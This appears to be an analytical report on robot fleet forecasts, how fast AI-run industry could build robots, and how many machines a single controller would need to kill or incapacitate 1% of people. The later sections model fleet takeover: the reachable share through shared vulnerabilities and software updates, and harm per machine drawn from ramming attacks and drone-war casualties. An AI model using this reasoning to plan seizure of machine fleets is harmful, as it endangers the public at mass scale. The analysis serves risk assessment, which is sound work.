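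On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's regulator concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

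Cruise might have survived the crash alone, but it also lost regulators' trust in the dispute over disclosure, and GM was already losing a great deal of money on the business. Waymo kept operating and expanding in the same city. A serious accident can therefore reduce one company's fleet to zero without stopping the industry, which makes a forecast for a single operator much riskier than one for the world.

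A failure can also affect demand for other companies' cars. Semafor's *Safety fears could slow China’s robotaxi rollout* (2026) reports that Chinese consumers became less willing to ride in robotaxis after the stoppage in Wuhan, which affected at least 100 of them. The formula has no term for this effect. Forecasters could add one by assuming, say, that a major accident delays the industry by a year or two each decade, but few publish such an assumption.

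### Higher forecasts since 2025

Recent revisions have mostly gone up. The changes below come from Goldman Sachs for robotaxis and Morgan Stanley for humanoids.

| Forecast | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in China, 2026 | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| Robotaxis in China, 2030 | 474,000, then 632,000 | 705,000 |
| Robotaxis in China, 2035 | 2.5 million | 3.1 million |
| Robotaxis worldwide, 2030 | "a few million" | about 1 million |
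| Humanoids shipped in China, 2026 | 14,000, then 28,000 | 50,000 |
| Humanoids shipped in China, 2030 | 262,000 | 446,000 |

Goldman Sachs raised its 2030 forecast for China's fleet by 49% between May 2025 and April 2026, but the increase doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was too low. The old forecast for 2026 was well above the likely size of China's fleet. The bank had counted 5,000 vehicles in 2025, according to the Miami Herald, and expected the fleet to almost triple. The same research note rated WeRide's shares a "buy" and forecast that the company's fleet would grow from 2,800 to 415,000 vehicles by 2032.

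Goldman Sachs cut its worldwide forecast from a few million commercial vehicles to 1 million, as the table shows. The earlier forecast came with a projected market of more than $25 billion in 2030. Spread over 3 million vehicles, $25 billion would be only about $23 per vehicle per day, perhaps the fare from two or three rides, so the new figure is easier to believe. The bank has also acknowledged that higher levels of automation arrived more slowly than it forecast in 2022, which it blamed on technology and regulation.

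Morgan Stanley's forecasts for humanoids were too low. The bank raised its 2026 forecast for China in January and again in June (Popa, 2026, *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*). Chinese shipments passed the January figure before October. If the fourth quarter matches the third, China will ship about 51,000 humanoids in 2026.

Morgan Stanley increased its 2030 forecast by raising the starting point, and barely changed the growth rate. If the old forecast of 262,000 went with 28,000 in 2026, it implied growth of about 75% a year. The new figures imply 73%.

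The bank's reasons for the increase are also weaker than the number suggests. In June it cited a fast move into commercial use, and there were real orders. China's State Grid, for example, ordered 500 humanoids and thousands of other robots (卜, *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段*, 2026). But the same forecast expected about 70% of the year's shipments to be half-size robots, mostly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer service. By November the bank expected only small-scale commercial use in 2027, with wide adoption still distant (Webindia123, *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*, 2026). It said that spending on development can bring in orders before customers have much practical use for the robots. Such orders could stop quickly if the development money ran out.

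A week before Morgan Stanley's June revision, Deutsche Bank doubled its own 2026 forecast for humanoids, also to 50,000. This agreement may add little confidence in the figure, because bank analysts visit the same factories and read one another's reports.

### A range for 2035

Early forecasts for robotaxis and delivery drones were roughly five to ten years too soon, but applying the same delay to today's forecasts can give wrong results. If Goldman Sachs's current forecast for robotaxis ran ten years late, the world would have only 7,000 in 2035, half as many as it has now, so a ten-year correction is already wrong. A five-year delay would give 1 million in 2035, which is possible.

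The humanoid forecasts, by contrast, may need correcting upward. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 about 3.6-fold within a year. Multiplying its forecast of 13 million humanoids in use in 2035 by the same factor gives 46 million, but a forecasting error for an industry's first year of mass production is weak evidence of the error for its tenth. Small delays also cause larger errors when growth is fast. If a fleet doubles every year, a forecast that is five years early is 32 times too high in its target year.

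The spread of current forecasts is a better basis for a range, even though it has failed before. Every forecast of self-driving cars in 2020 was too high for cars that could drive with nobody aboard. For 2035, forecasts run from 0.7 million to 6 million robotaxis and from roughly 4 million to 13 million humanoids, after an allowance for worn-out robots. Adding the two gives:

low: 0.7 million + 4 million = about 5 million

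high: 6 million + 13 million = 19 million

Delivery drones would add at most a few hundred thousand in the United States. The total includes both cars and much lighter machines. Many of the humanoids would still work with a person nearby, so the number able to act alone could be well below 5 million.

Private cars could push the total well above 19 million. Neither robotaxi forecast includes customers' Teslas, and 14 to 16.5 million of those could have AI4 or newer computers by the end of 2030. Whether they count as driverless in 2035 depends more on software and permission than on manufacturing, and forecasters have been especially bad at predicting those two.

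## How fast robot production could grow if AI runs it

Forecasts of robot fleets for 2035 assume that people design the robots, run the factories and judge whether a robot is worth its price. These assumptions would no longer hold if AI could do most human work. Robots would be worth buying for far more jobs, and the same AI could help to build them. Published estimates of production in this case range from a few million to a billion humanoids a year, with most placing this within five years of such AI arriving. Makers will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. The lower estimates are supported by much better evidence, but even they are well above the market forecasts for 2030.

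### From AI managers to robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines an industrial explosion as a period in which physical production keeps speeding up because machines build more machines, and divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example through a camera and an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average. They arrive at about ten times today's physical output by also counting better-run firms and office workers who move to manual jobs. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin quickly. But the tenfold figure is uncertain, and one reader doubted that the manual workforce could double in a short time.

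Robots and other machines then take over physical work until they can do every job in the economy, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the doubling time would be around a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. In the last stage they describe, which is much more speculative, very small machines copy themselves even faster.

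*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that growth in AI-run robot production would start later than rapid progress in AI itself, and be slower. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, whereas robot technology may take one to four years to double. The paper also predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

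The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically even if research were not automated.

### Converting car factories

The quickest way to get more robot factories may be to convert the ones that make cars. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates their capacity by weight, assuming that a car plant could turn out half as many kilograms of robot as it now does of car:

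90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could perhaps reach that number in under five years. Car output has since grown a little. According to OICA's *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, the world built 96.4 million vehicles in 2025, 34.5 million of them in China.

Converting car production to humanoids by weight gives a generous estimate, because a humanoid has many more joints and motors per kilogram than a car. Using floor space gives a much lower one. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, compared with 0.1 cars. At that density, all the world's car plants together would make about 87 million humanoids a year, a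 tenth of Todd's figure. The robot density comes from the planned capacity of one small factory, so larger plants may well make more robots per square foot, but probably not ten times more.

The usual precedent is the Second World War, when American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 and made tanks, aircraft and engines instead. But Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in 1941 and did not produce a bomber an hour until 1944.

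Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after such shocks. The last column applies the faster rate to humanoid production, starting from 54,000 a year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | Years to a billion humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6.6 |
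| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 15 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 6.4 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 19 |

None of these precedents reaches a billion within five years, and the American war effort lasted only about four. In Todd's slow case, car factories don't help and output doubles every year, so getting from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make the process two to ten times faster than anything in history.

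Conversion itself can be quick. Ford refitted a plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. These requirements are modest compared with the existing car industry, which builds nearly 100 million vehicles a year.

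### The arithmetic of doubling

Once robots build robots, a simple formula describes the fleet:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the number of robots at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. Going from 100,000 robots to 10 million takes 6.6 doublings, and reaching a billion takes 13.3. The table assumes that growth of this kind begins in January 2028 with 100,000 capable robots. If it began a year later, every date would be a year later.

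| Doubling time | 10 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| One year | August 2034 | April 2041 |
| Three months | August 2029 | April 2031 |
| One year at first, halved after every three doublings | August 2032 | September 2033 |

The starting number matters less than it seems. If only 10,000 of the robots were usable, growth would be delayed by 3.3 years if production doubles every year, or by ten months if it doubles every three months.

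The last row follows from Davidson and Hadshar's point that robots get cheaper to make as the industry gains experience. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the fleet. The version in the table would produce an infinite number of robots after six years, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then.

For a fleet that has outgrown human labour, d is the time that a robot factory takes to reproduce itself, together with the mines, power stations and suppliers behind it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates this from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017 and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. In his more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the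 growth rate with equipment running for much longer hours than now is 0.788 a year:

d = ln 2 / 0.788 = 0.88 years, or between ten and eleven months

Construction delays lengthen this, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would be 20 months. The cost of the robots hardly matters, because they are a small part of the machinery such an economy needs.

A calculation supports a doubling time of one year, but none supports three months, at least with known technology. Davidson and Hadshar point out that rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly but not that factories can. Doubling every three months would also mean making nearly 3 billion robots a year by the time the fleet reaches a billion, three times the output Todd expects from all the world's car plants combined.

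Early growth could be faster than d suggests, because the first robot makers can buy steel, motors and electricity from the existing economy. Humanoid shipments have been doubling much faster than once a year without humanoids helping to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. The fleet may therefore reach 10 million sooner than the one-year path implies, but reaching a billion depends much more on how fast heavy industry can grow.

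### Which parts would run out first

Today's suppliers could not support even a million humanoids a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The first five rows below give Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids the world could build each year if robot makers bought the entire current supply of a given part.

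| Part or material | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Heavy rare earths for magnets | about 80 million |
| Light rare earths for magnets | about 95 million |
| Batteries, at 2 kWh per robot | about 1 billion |

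The rare-earth rows use figures from Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. He estimates that each humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kg of strong magnets, compared with an average of 1.4 kg in an electric car. Making ten million robots a year would use about a tenth of the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024, and making a billion a year would use more than ten times the amount sold that year.

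Designers can use less of one scarce component by using more of another. Chinese humanoids tend to use large motors with little gearing, which need more magnet material and fewer precision reducers, while Western ones tend to do the reverse. Motors with ordinary ferrite magnets are about 30% heavier but would probably work for most joints outside the hands. Alden worries more about the political risk that a boom might happen mainly in China, because China dominates the supply of heavy rare earths and restricts their export.

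Battery supply looks like less of a constraint than some people fear. At 2 kWh each, a billion robots a year would need 2 billion kWh of batteries. That is about what the world already makes in a year, though robots would have to compete with cars for them. In a reply to readers, Todd mentioned seeing a suggestion that this many robots would instead need ten times current lithium production.

Reducer makers can expand, since their work requires accuracy to micrometres but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. They imagine such a surge at the end of 2027, with ordinary human engineers in charge. In that scenario, the industry could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

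Drone production could grow much faster because it doesn't need purpose-built factories. About 16 million drones were built in 2025, and Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030. Most would be small, but counting only humanoids would miss the largest increase in the number of machines.

These estimates leave out superintelligent management and robots that build robots, so they are a lower bound for a world with both. They also make the highest forecasts hard to accept. A commenter in the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* expected production of a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. In one published scenario of rapid AI progress, AI directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and new factories make a million robots a month within about a year. That is 12 million a year, more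 than Denain and Rivière think plausible after three years. Better management could speed this up, but the first new reducer plants would still take months to build and equip.

### Supply chains, repairs, permits and buyers

A reader familiar with manufacturing objected to Todd that factories rarely limit production. Car plants depend on many nearby suppliers, and one missing part stops the line. The reader also expected robots to take 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production, because workers still build such precise machines by hand. The point about suppliers is sound, and the reducer figures support it. The 20-year forecast now looks too slow, since Chinese manufacturers already ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year.

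Computer chips could be a harder limit. In the discussion of Binder's first article, one critic argued that chipmaking is too complex and slow to expand for money alone to solve the problem. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. His own figures allow a rough check. He assumes that matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, and that a server with eight processors delivers 30. At that rate:

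10 million robots / 30 × 8 = 2.7 million processors

1 billion robots / 30 × 8 = 267 million processors

The first number is manageable, but the second is probably many years of present output, unless the software becomes far more efficient, which it may. The brain estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low.

Running the robots takes fairly little power. Binder assumes about 1 kW each, so 10 million would use 10 GW, the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A billion would use more than a quarter of the world's present electricity. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that a solar panel needs time to generate the energy it takes to make another panel. If that takes about a year, a solar-powered economy can't double much faster than once a year. Another reader answered that duckweed, a water plant, doubles in days on sunlight, so no law of physics sets the limit at a year.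 That is true, but nobody can yet build solar panels the way duckweed grows.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, worries about how reliable robots will be in the real world. He argued in Asterisk that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however cheap it is. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more robots. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, replied that software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful and remove most of the long wait for a prototype.

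Wear also increases the output needed. If robots last three years, a fleet that doubles every year needs only a seventh more output than one whose robots never wear out. If they last one year, it needs twice as much. Todd assumes that robots work around the clock for three years and that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year. One commenter thought this maintenance estimate was far too low, because a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years.

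Permits and public opposition could slow the growth of robot production. Binder accepts that regulation will cause delays but doubts that it can stop the growth, because a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. This is plausible for rival powers, though it assumes that governments see the advantage early and give it more weight than voters' anger. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, leaves open whether governments have often blocked such valuable innovations for decades.

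Some people question whether there would be enough buyers. One reader of Binder's article objected that nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that factories can buy from one another, and that states in an arms race have no natural point at which to stop buying. Binder also calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The whole economy could therefore double more than three times before demand from ordinary consumers ran short.

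Binder's calculation shows what machines could do once they no longer need workers, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build such an economy. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, made the same criticism, writing that Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

### When the growth could start

The newest forecasts of AI progress make an early start seem more plausible. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their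 AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century.

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and the experts' milestone excludes physical work, so neither forecast covers factory production. Even if an AI can design a better gearbox in an afternoon, manufacturing it takes additional time.

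If the earliest dates are right, the surge that Denain and Rivière place at the end of 2027 would come at about the right time. They consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, which implies a fleet of roughly 3 to 7 million by then, compared with about a million from market forecasts. Starting from 5 million, the fleet would reach a billion in 2038 if it doubled every year, or in late 2032 if it doubled every three months. If the experts' median is right, none of this would begin until the middle of the century.

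A surge in robot production would be hard to hide. Reducer plants and robot factories take at least six months to build, even in China, so orders for machine tools and new construction would rise well before the robots appeared.

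## How many machines population-scale harm would take

No fleet of robotaxis, drones or humanoids that forecasters expect by 2035 is large enough to kill or permanently incapacitate 1% of the world's people, unless each machine harms far more people than the evidence suggests. Harming that many people would take about 830 million machines under round-number assumptions. Reaching the threshold for a single country would take fewer machines, and the United States could come closer to it than most other countries.

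### The threshold formula

The number of machines needed depends on four quantities:

N = D / (r × m × h)

- **N** is the number of machines in the fleet.
- **D** is the number of people harmed, meaning killed or permanently incapacitated.
- **r** is the reachable share, the part of the fleet that one controller could command at once.
- **m** is the share of reached machines that can move near people at that time. A robotaxi in traffic counts, but one with a flat battery in a locked depot doesn't.
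- **h** is the average number of people each moving machine harms before someone stops it or it breaks down. The average includes machines that harm nobody.

One percent of the world's population is about 83 million people. Suppose that one controller could reach half of a fleet, a fifth of those machines could move near people, and each of them harmed one person:

N = 83 million / (0.5 × 0.2 × 1) = 830 million

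That is more than the 583 million connected cars that Berg Insight forecasts for 2030, and about 140 times the 6 million robotaxis that Goldman Sachs expects in 2035. Other robotaxi forecasts are lower. Counterpoint Research's *Global Robotaxi Vehicle Sales and Services Market Forecast* (2026) gives 3.6 million, and the Australian bank Macquarie expects just over 3 million, according to Gasgoo's *Macquarie*. The range in BCG's *The Evolution of the Robotaxi* (2026) starts at 700,000, which is almost 1,200 times too few.

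The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Machines needed for 1% of the world |
|---|---|
| r = 0.5, m = 0.2, h = 1 | 830 million |
| r raised to 1 | 415 million |
| r lowered to 0.1 | 4.2 billion |
| m raised to 1 | 166 million |
| m lowered to 0.05 | 3.3 billion |
| h raised to 10 | 83 million |
| h lowered to 0.1 | 8.3 billion |
| r, m and h all equal to 1 | 83 million |

Because r and m are shares, neither can exceed 1, and raising both to 1 would divide the number of machines needed by ten. h has no such limit, so it has the most influence on the result. For 6 million robotaxis to reach the threshold, each would have to harm about 14 people, even if one controller reached every car and all of them were moving. With r and m as in the example, each would have to harm about 138.

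The estimate for connected cars seems more sensitive to the inputs. Doubling r lowers the number required to 415 million, which is below the forecast for 2030. But nobody can drive most of those cars remotely, so m is close to zero for them, and when m is zero no fleet is large enough to cause population-scale harm.

### One country, and one person in ten

Dividing the formula by population turns it into a test that works for a country of any size. A fleet can reach the 1% mark if there are no more than this many people per machine:

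people per machine = 100 × r × m × h

For the 10% mark, the 100 becomes 10. With the example's inputs, a country would need one machine per ten people to reach 1%, and one per person to reach 10%. The upper limits in the table below assume that r, m and h are all 1.

| Population | 1%, example inputs | 1%, upper limit | 10%, example inputs | 10%, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 8.3 billion | 830 million | 83 million | 8.3 billion | 830 million |
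| China, 1.4 billion | 140 million | 14 million | 1.4 billion | 140 million |
| United States, 340 million | 34 million | 3.4 million | 340 million | 34 million |
| A country of 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 million |

Goldman Sachs forecasts 3.1 million robotaxis in China in 2035, according to Internet Info Agency. For population-scale harm, that fleet would have to be about 45 times as large on the example inputs, or 4.5 times as large at the upper limit. Goldman Sachs expects 3 million autonomous vehicles in the United States in 2035, about an eighth fewer than needed at the upper limit, so a slightly higher h would be enough. Even then, one controller would have to reach every vehicle from every maker while all of them were moving.

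The world already has enough cars to reach the 1% mark on the example inputs, if every one of them could drive itself. Hedges & Company's *How Many Cars Are There In The World?* (2026) counts 1.699 billion cars, vans and trucks, or one for every 4.9 people. Counting only cars, *Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025* gives 6.9 people per registered car, down from 48.2 in 1950.

The number of vehicles per person varies enormously between countries. Hedges & Company count 0.89 in the United States and 0.004, or one vehicle for every 250 people, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If self-driving cars spread in the same pattern, some rich countries would pass the national threshold while most poor ones stayed far below it.

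### How many people one machine might harm

No one has measured h for remotely controlled machines, so any estimate has to borrow from other kinds of harm. Ordinary traffic provides a low guide. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million. Dividing by the number of vehicles gives:

1.16 million / 1.699 billion = 0.0007, or one death per 1,460 vehicles a year

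The two totals don't match exactly, because nearly a third of the dead were motorcyclists and the vehicle count excludes motorcycles. Leaving out those deaths gives one per 2,200 vehicles, which understates the rate because cars hit many motorcyclists. The figure also omits survivors with permanent injuries. A much bigger problem is that almost all drivers are trying not to hit anyone, so road deaths measure how dangerous vehicles are in normal use. The deaths also accumulate over a year, whereas a controller might keep command of a fleet for only hours.

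Vehicle attacks give a high-end guide to how many people one machine might kill. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025) counts 27 attacks worldwide between November 2024 and July 2025 that killed 76 people, an average of 2.8 per attack.

That average varies widely by country and can depend on a single attack. The United States had 85 attacks from 2012 onwards and 56 deaths, or 0.7 per attack, while China had 20 attacks and 163 deaths, or about 8 per attack. France had 12 attacks and 88 deaths, but 86 of those deaths were from the 2016 attack in Nice. Death counts also exclude injuries. An attack in Liverpool in May 2025 injured more than 50 people and killed none.

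These averages are probably too high for a whole fleet. In each attack, a person chose to do harm and had some control over the time and place, whereas a fleet average would include every car that hit a wall or stopped at the first obstacle. If thousands of machines became dangerous at once, people would get off the streets, which would lower h, but hospitals would be overwhelmed, which would raise the number of deaths.

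With r and m as in the example, harming 1% of the world would take about 300 million machines if h is 2.8, and 1.2 trillion if h is 0.0007. The two guides to h differ by a factor of about 4,000, so we can't use them to judge whether the example's h of 1 is reasonable.

### Military drones

Military drones are a better check on the example, because they are built as weapons and armies use them in very large numbers. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026), Ukraine says its drones made 819,737 filmed strikes in 2025 and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers. That is about 0.3 people per successful strike. In *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports about 193,500 killed or seriously wounded in the first half of 2026, or 0.2 per strike. Many strikes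 hit vehicles and equipment instead of people.

Casualties per drone built must be lower still, since many drones miss, crash or lose their signal. To calculate that figure, we would need to know how many drones Ukraine makes, and its officials disagree. A defence ministry official put production at four million a year in June (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). In July, President Zelensky said it was 10 million and announced a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

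The 10 million figure may reflect what the factories could make, and the four million figure what the ministry can afford. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million a year for first-person-view drones alone, small drones that a pilot steers through an on-board camera. The growth rate depends heavily on which figure is used. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gives about 2.2 million drones for 2024. Reaching 10 million two years later would mean doubling every 11 months, while reaching four million would mean doubling every 28 months.

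If casualties continue at the rate of early 2026, the year's total will be about 387,000:

387,000 / 10 million = 0.04 per drone built

387,000 / 4 million = 0.10 per drone built

This measure already accounts for drones that never flew or never reached their targets, so it corresponds to the whole product r × m × h. In the worked example that product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10. The example therefore assumes that the average car or robot in a fleet would do at least as much harm as the average Ukrainian military drone. That seems pessimistic for machines not designed as weapons. But soldiers spread out, take cover and jam radio signals, so casualties per drone might be higher among people without such protection. All the casualty figures come from one side in the war.

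Even so, these drones have come closer to a national threshold than any civilian fleet. The two casualty totals add up to about 430,000 people over 18 months, or 0.3% of Russia's population of roughly 145 million. At the pace of early 2026, the total since January 2025 would reach 1% of the population around the start of 2029. Some serious wounds don't cause lasting incapacity, so the true date would be later.

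Doing this takes a large army, because a pilot flies almost every one of these drones. The drones also come from many makers (OSW counts 183 new companies in Ukraine's aerospace industry in 2024 alone), so one company's software would reach only a small part of the total. Annual output also overstates the number available at any moment. If the average drone made its last flight three months after leaving the factory, production of 10 million a year would support a stock of 2.5 million.

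### How much of a fleet one controller could reach

The reachable share has three parts:

r = share under one controller × share online × share that has received the software or command

Only the first part has usable data. Toyota had about a tenth of the world's connected cars at the end of 2024. Waymo has roughly 30% of robotaxis, and AgiBot has a similar share of humanoids. Amazon has between a third and two-thirds of mobile robots in warehouses and factories, and DJI may have made 70% of civilian drones. The most concentrated fleets are among the least able to harm the public, because Amazon's robots work in closed buildings and most of DJI's drones are switched off.

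No public figures exist for the share of a fleet that is online at one time. The share is presumably close to 100% for robotaxis in service, because their operators need a link to each vehicle while it works. It must be lower for private cars, which shut down most of their electronics when parked.

Updates can take much longer to arrive than direct commands. Suppose that half the cars in a fleet install an update within a week, at a steady rate. After one day, about 9% would have it. If half the cars were online, Toyota's reachable share of all connected cars after that day would be:

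r = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.0045

For Waymo, which sends its cars instructions directly, the same calculation might give 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.27, so the r of 0.5 in the worked example is too high for both. A slow update also gives the maker a chance to notice a problem in the first few thousand cars and stop the update.

A weakness shared by several makers' machines could push r above any single maker's share. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a sophisticated adversary might exploit a vulnerability that many robots have in common, but they don't estimate how many. The warning is credible because makers often buy software from the same suppliers. However, machines that share a component may still run different versions of it and connect to different servers.

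We can estimate m for robotaxis from their mileage. A Waymo car covers about 1,000 miles a week. If we assume it averages 15 miles an hour, it is moving for about 67 of the week's 168 hours, so m is about 0.4. Multiplying this by an r of 0.27 gives 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the example.

### All the fleets in one table

The table gives the counts and forecasts for each fleet. People per machine is the world's present population divided by the fleet's size, first for today and then for the latest year with a forecast. Population growth to 2035 would change the later figures by less than a tenth. A dash means no usable forecast exists.

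| Fleet | Late 2026 or latest count | 2030 | 2035 | Control level | Largest single controller | People per machine | 1% of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | 338 million | 583 million | 765 million | mostly 1–2 | Toyota, 29 million | 25, then 11 | no, most can't be driven remotely |
| Private self-driving cars | about 8 million | up to 30 million | 120–150 million | 3, some 4 later | BYD, over 2 million | 1,000, then 55–70 | at the upper limit only, from 2033–34 |
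| Robotaxis | 14,000 | 0.1–1 million | 0.7–6 million | mostly 4 | Waymo, 4,000–4,600 | 590,000, then 1,400–12,000 | no |
| Driverless delivery vans | 20,000–50,000 | up to 480,000 | – | 4 | Neolix and Zelos, over 10,000 each | 170,000–420,000, then 17,000 | no |
| Driverless trucks on public roads | hundreds | 24,000–40,000 in the US | about 1 million in the US and China | 4 | unclear | over 8 million, then about 9,000 | no |
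| All civilian drones | 5–10 million | – | – | mostly 2 | DJI, 3.5–7 million | 830–1,700 | no |
| Farm drones | 0.5–0.8 million | – | – | 3 | DJI, about 400,000 in 2024 | 10,000–17,000 | no |
| Delivery drones, US | 1,000–5,000 | 10,000–70,000 | up to 300,000 | 4 | probably Zipline, hundreds | 68,000–340,000 Americans, then 1,100 | no |
| Humanoids | 60,000–80,000 | 0.5–2 million | 4–13 million | mostly 3 | AgiBot, 20,000 | 100,000–140,000, then 640–2,100 | no |
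| Warehouse and factory mobile robots | 1.5–3 million | Amazon alone, 2–2.5 million | – | 4, in closed sites | Amazon, over 1 million | 2,800–5,500 | no |
| Pavement delivery robots | 10,000–20,000 | – | – | 4 | Starship, 2,700 | 420,000–830,000 | no |
| Four-legged robots | 50,000–150,000 | – | – | varies | Unitree, over 30,000 | 55,000–170,000 | no |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 80–120 million | – | – | 4, indoors | not known | 70–100 | no, h is practically zero |

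Private self-driving cars are the only fleet in the table that could cross the 1% mark for the world by 2035, and only if r, m and h were all 1. Their row combines today's 8 million cars, which need constant supervision, with forecast sales of cars that let the driver look away at least some of the time. The forecasts include cars that owners will have scrapped by 2035. A person could still brake in most of these cars.

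None of the fleets could cross the 10% mark for the world. Connected cars come closest in number, with a projected 765 million in 2035 against an upper limit of 830 million, but they do not meet the control requirement.

The single-controller column gives a firmer result, because no maker or operator in it has 83 million machines, or one for every 100 people in the world. Toyota would have about 77 million in 2035 if its share of all connected cars stayed at a tenth. If one of these companies lost control of all its machines and each machine harmed one person, that would be less than 1% of the world's people.

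AI-run production could overturn this for humanoids. A fleet of a billion would exceed the 830 million in the worked example, and on the fastest paths it could exist between late 2032 and 2038.

### What extinction would require

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI used a much higher threshold than 1%. Vermeer, its lead author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team's starting hypothesis was that in no scenario is AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". The team tested this against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but not against robot fleets as a separate threat.

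The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads were launched. It considered extinction through a pandemic or extreme warming possible but immensely difficult to bring about. Vermeer also calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An event could therefore far exceed the 10% mark without causing extinction.

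Harming everyone would take 83 billion machines on the example inputs, or ten for each person alive. The actual number would be higher, because m and h would fall as the survivors became fewer and more remote. Wheeled robots, for example, can't reach most islands or mountain villages.

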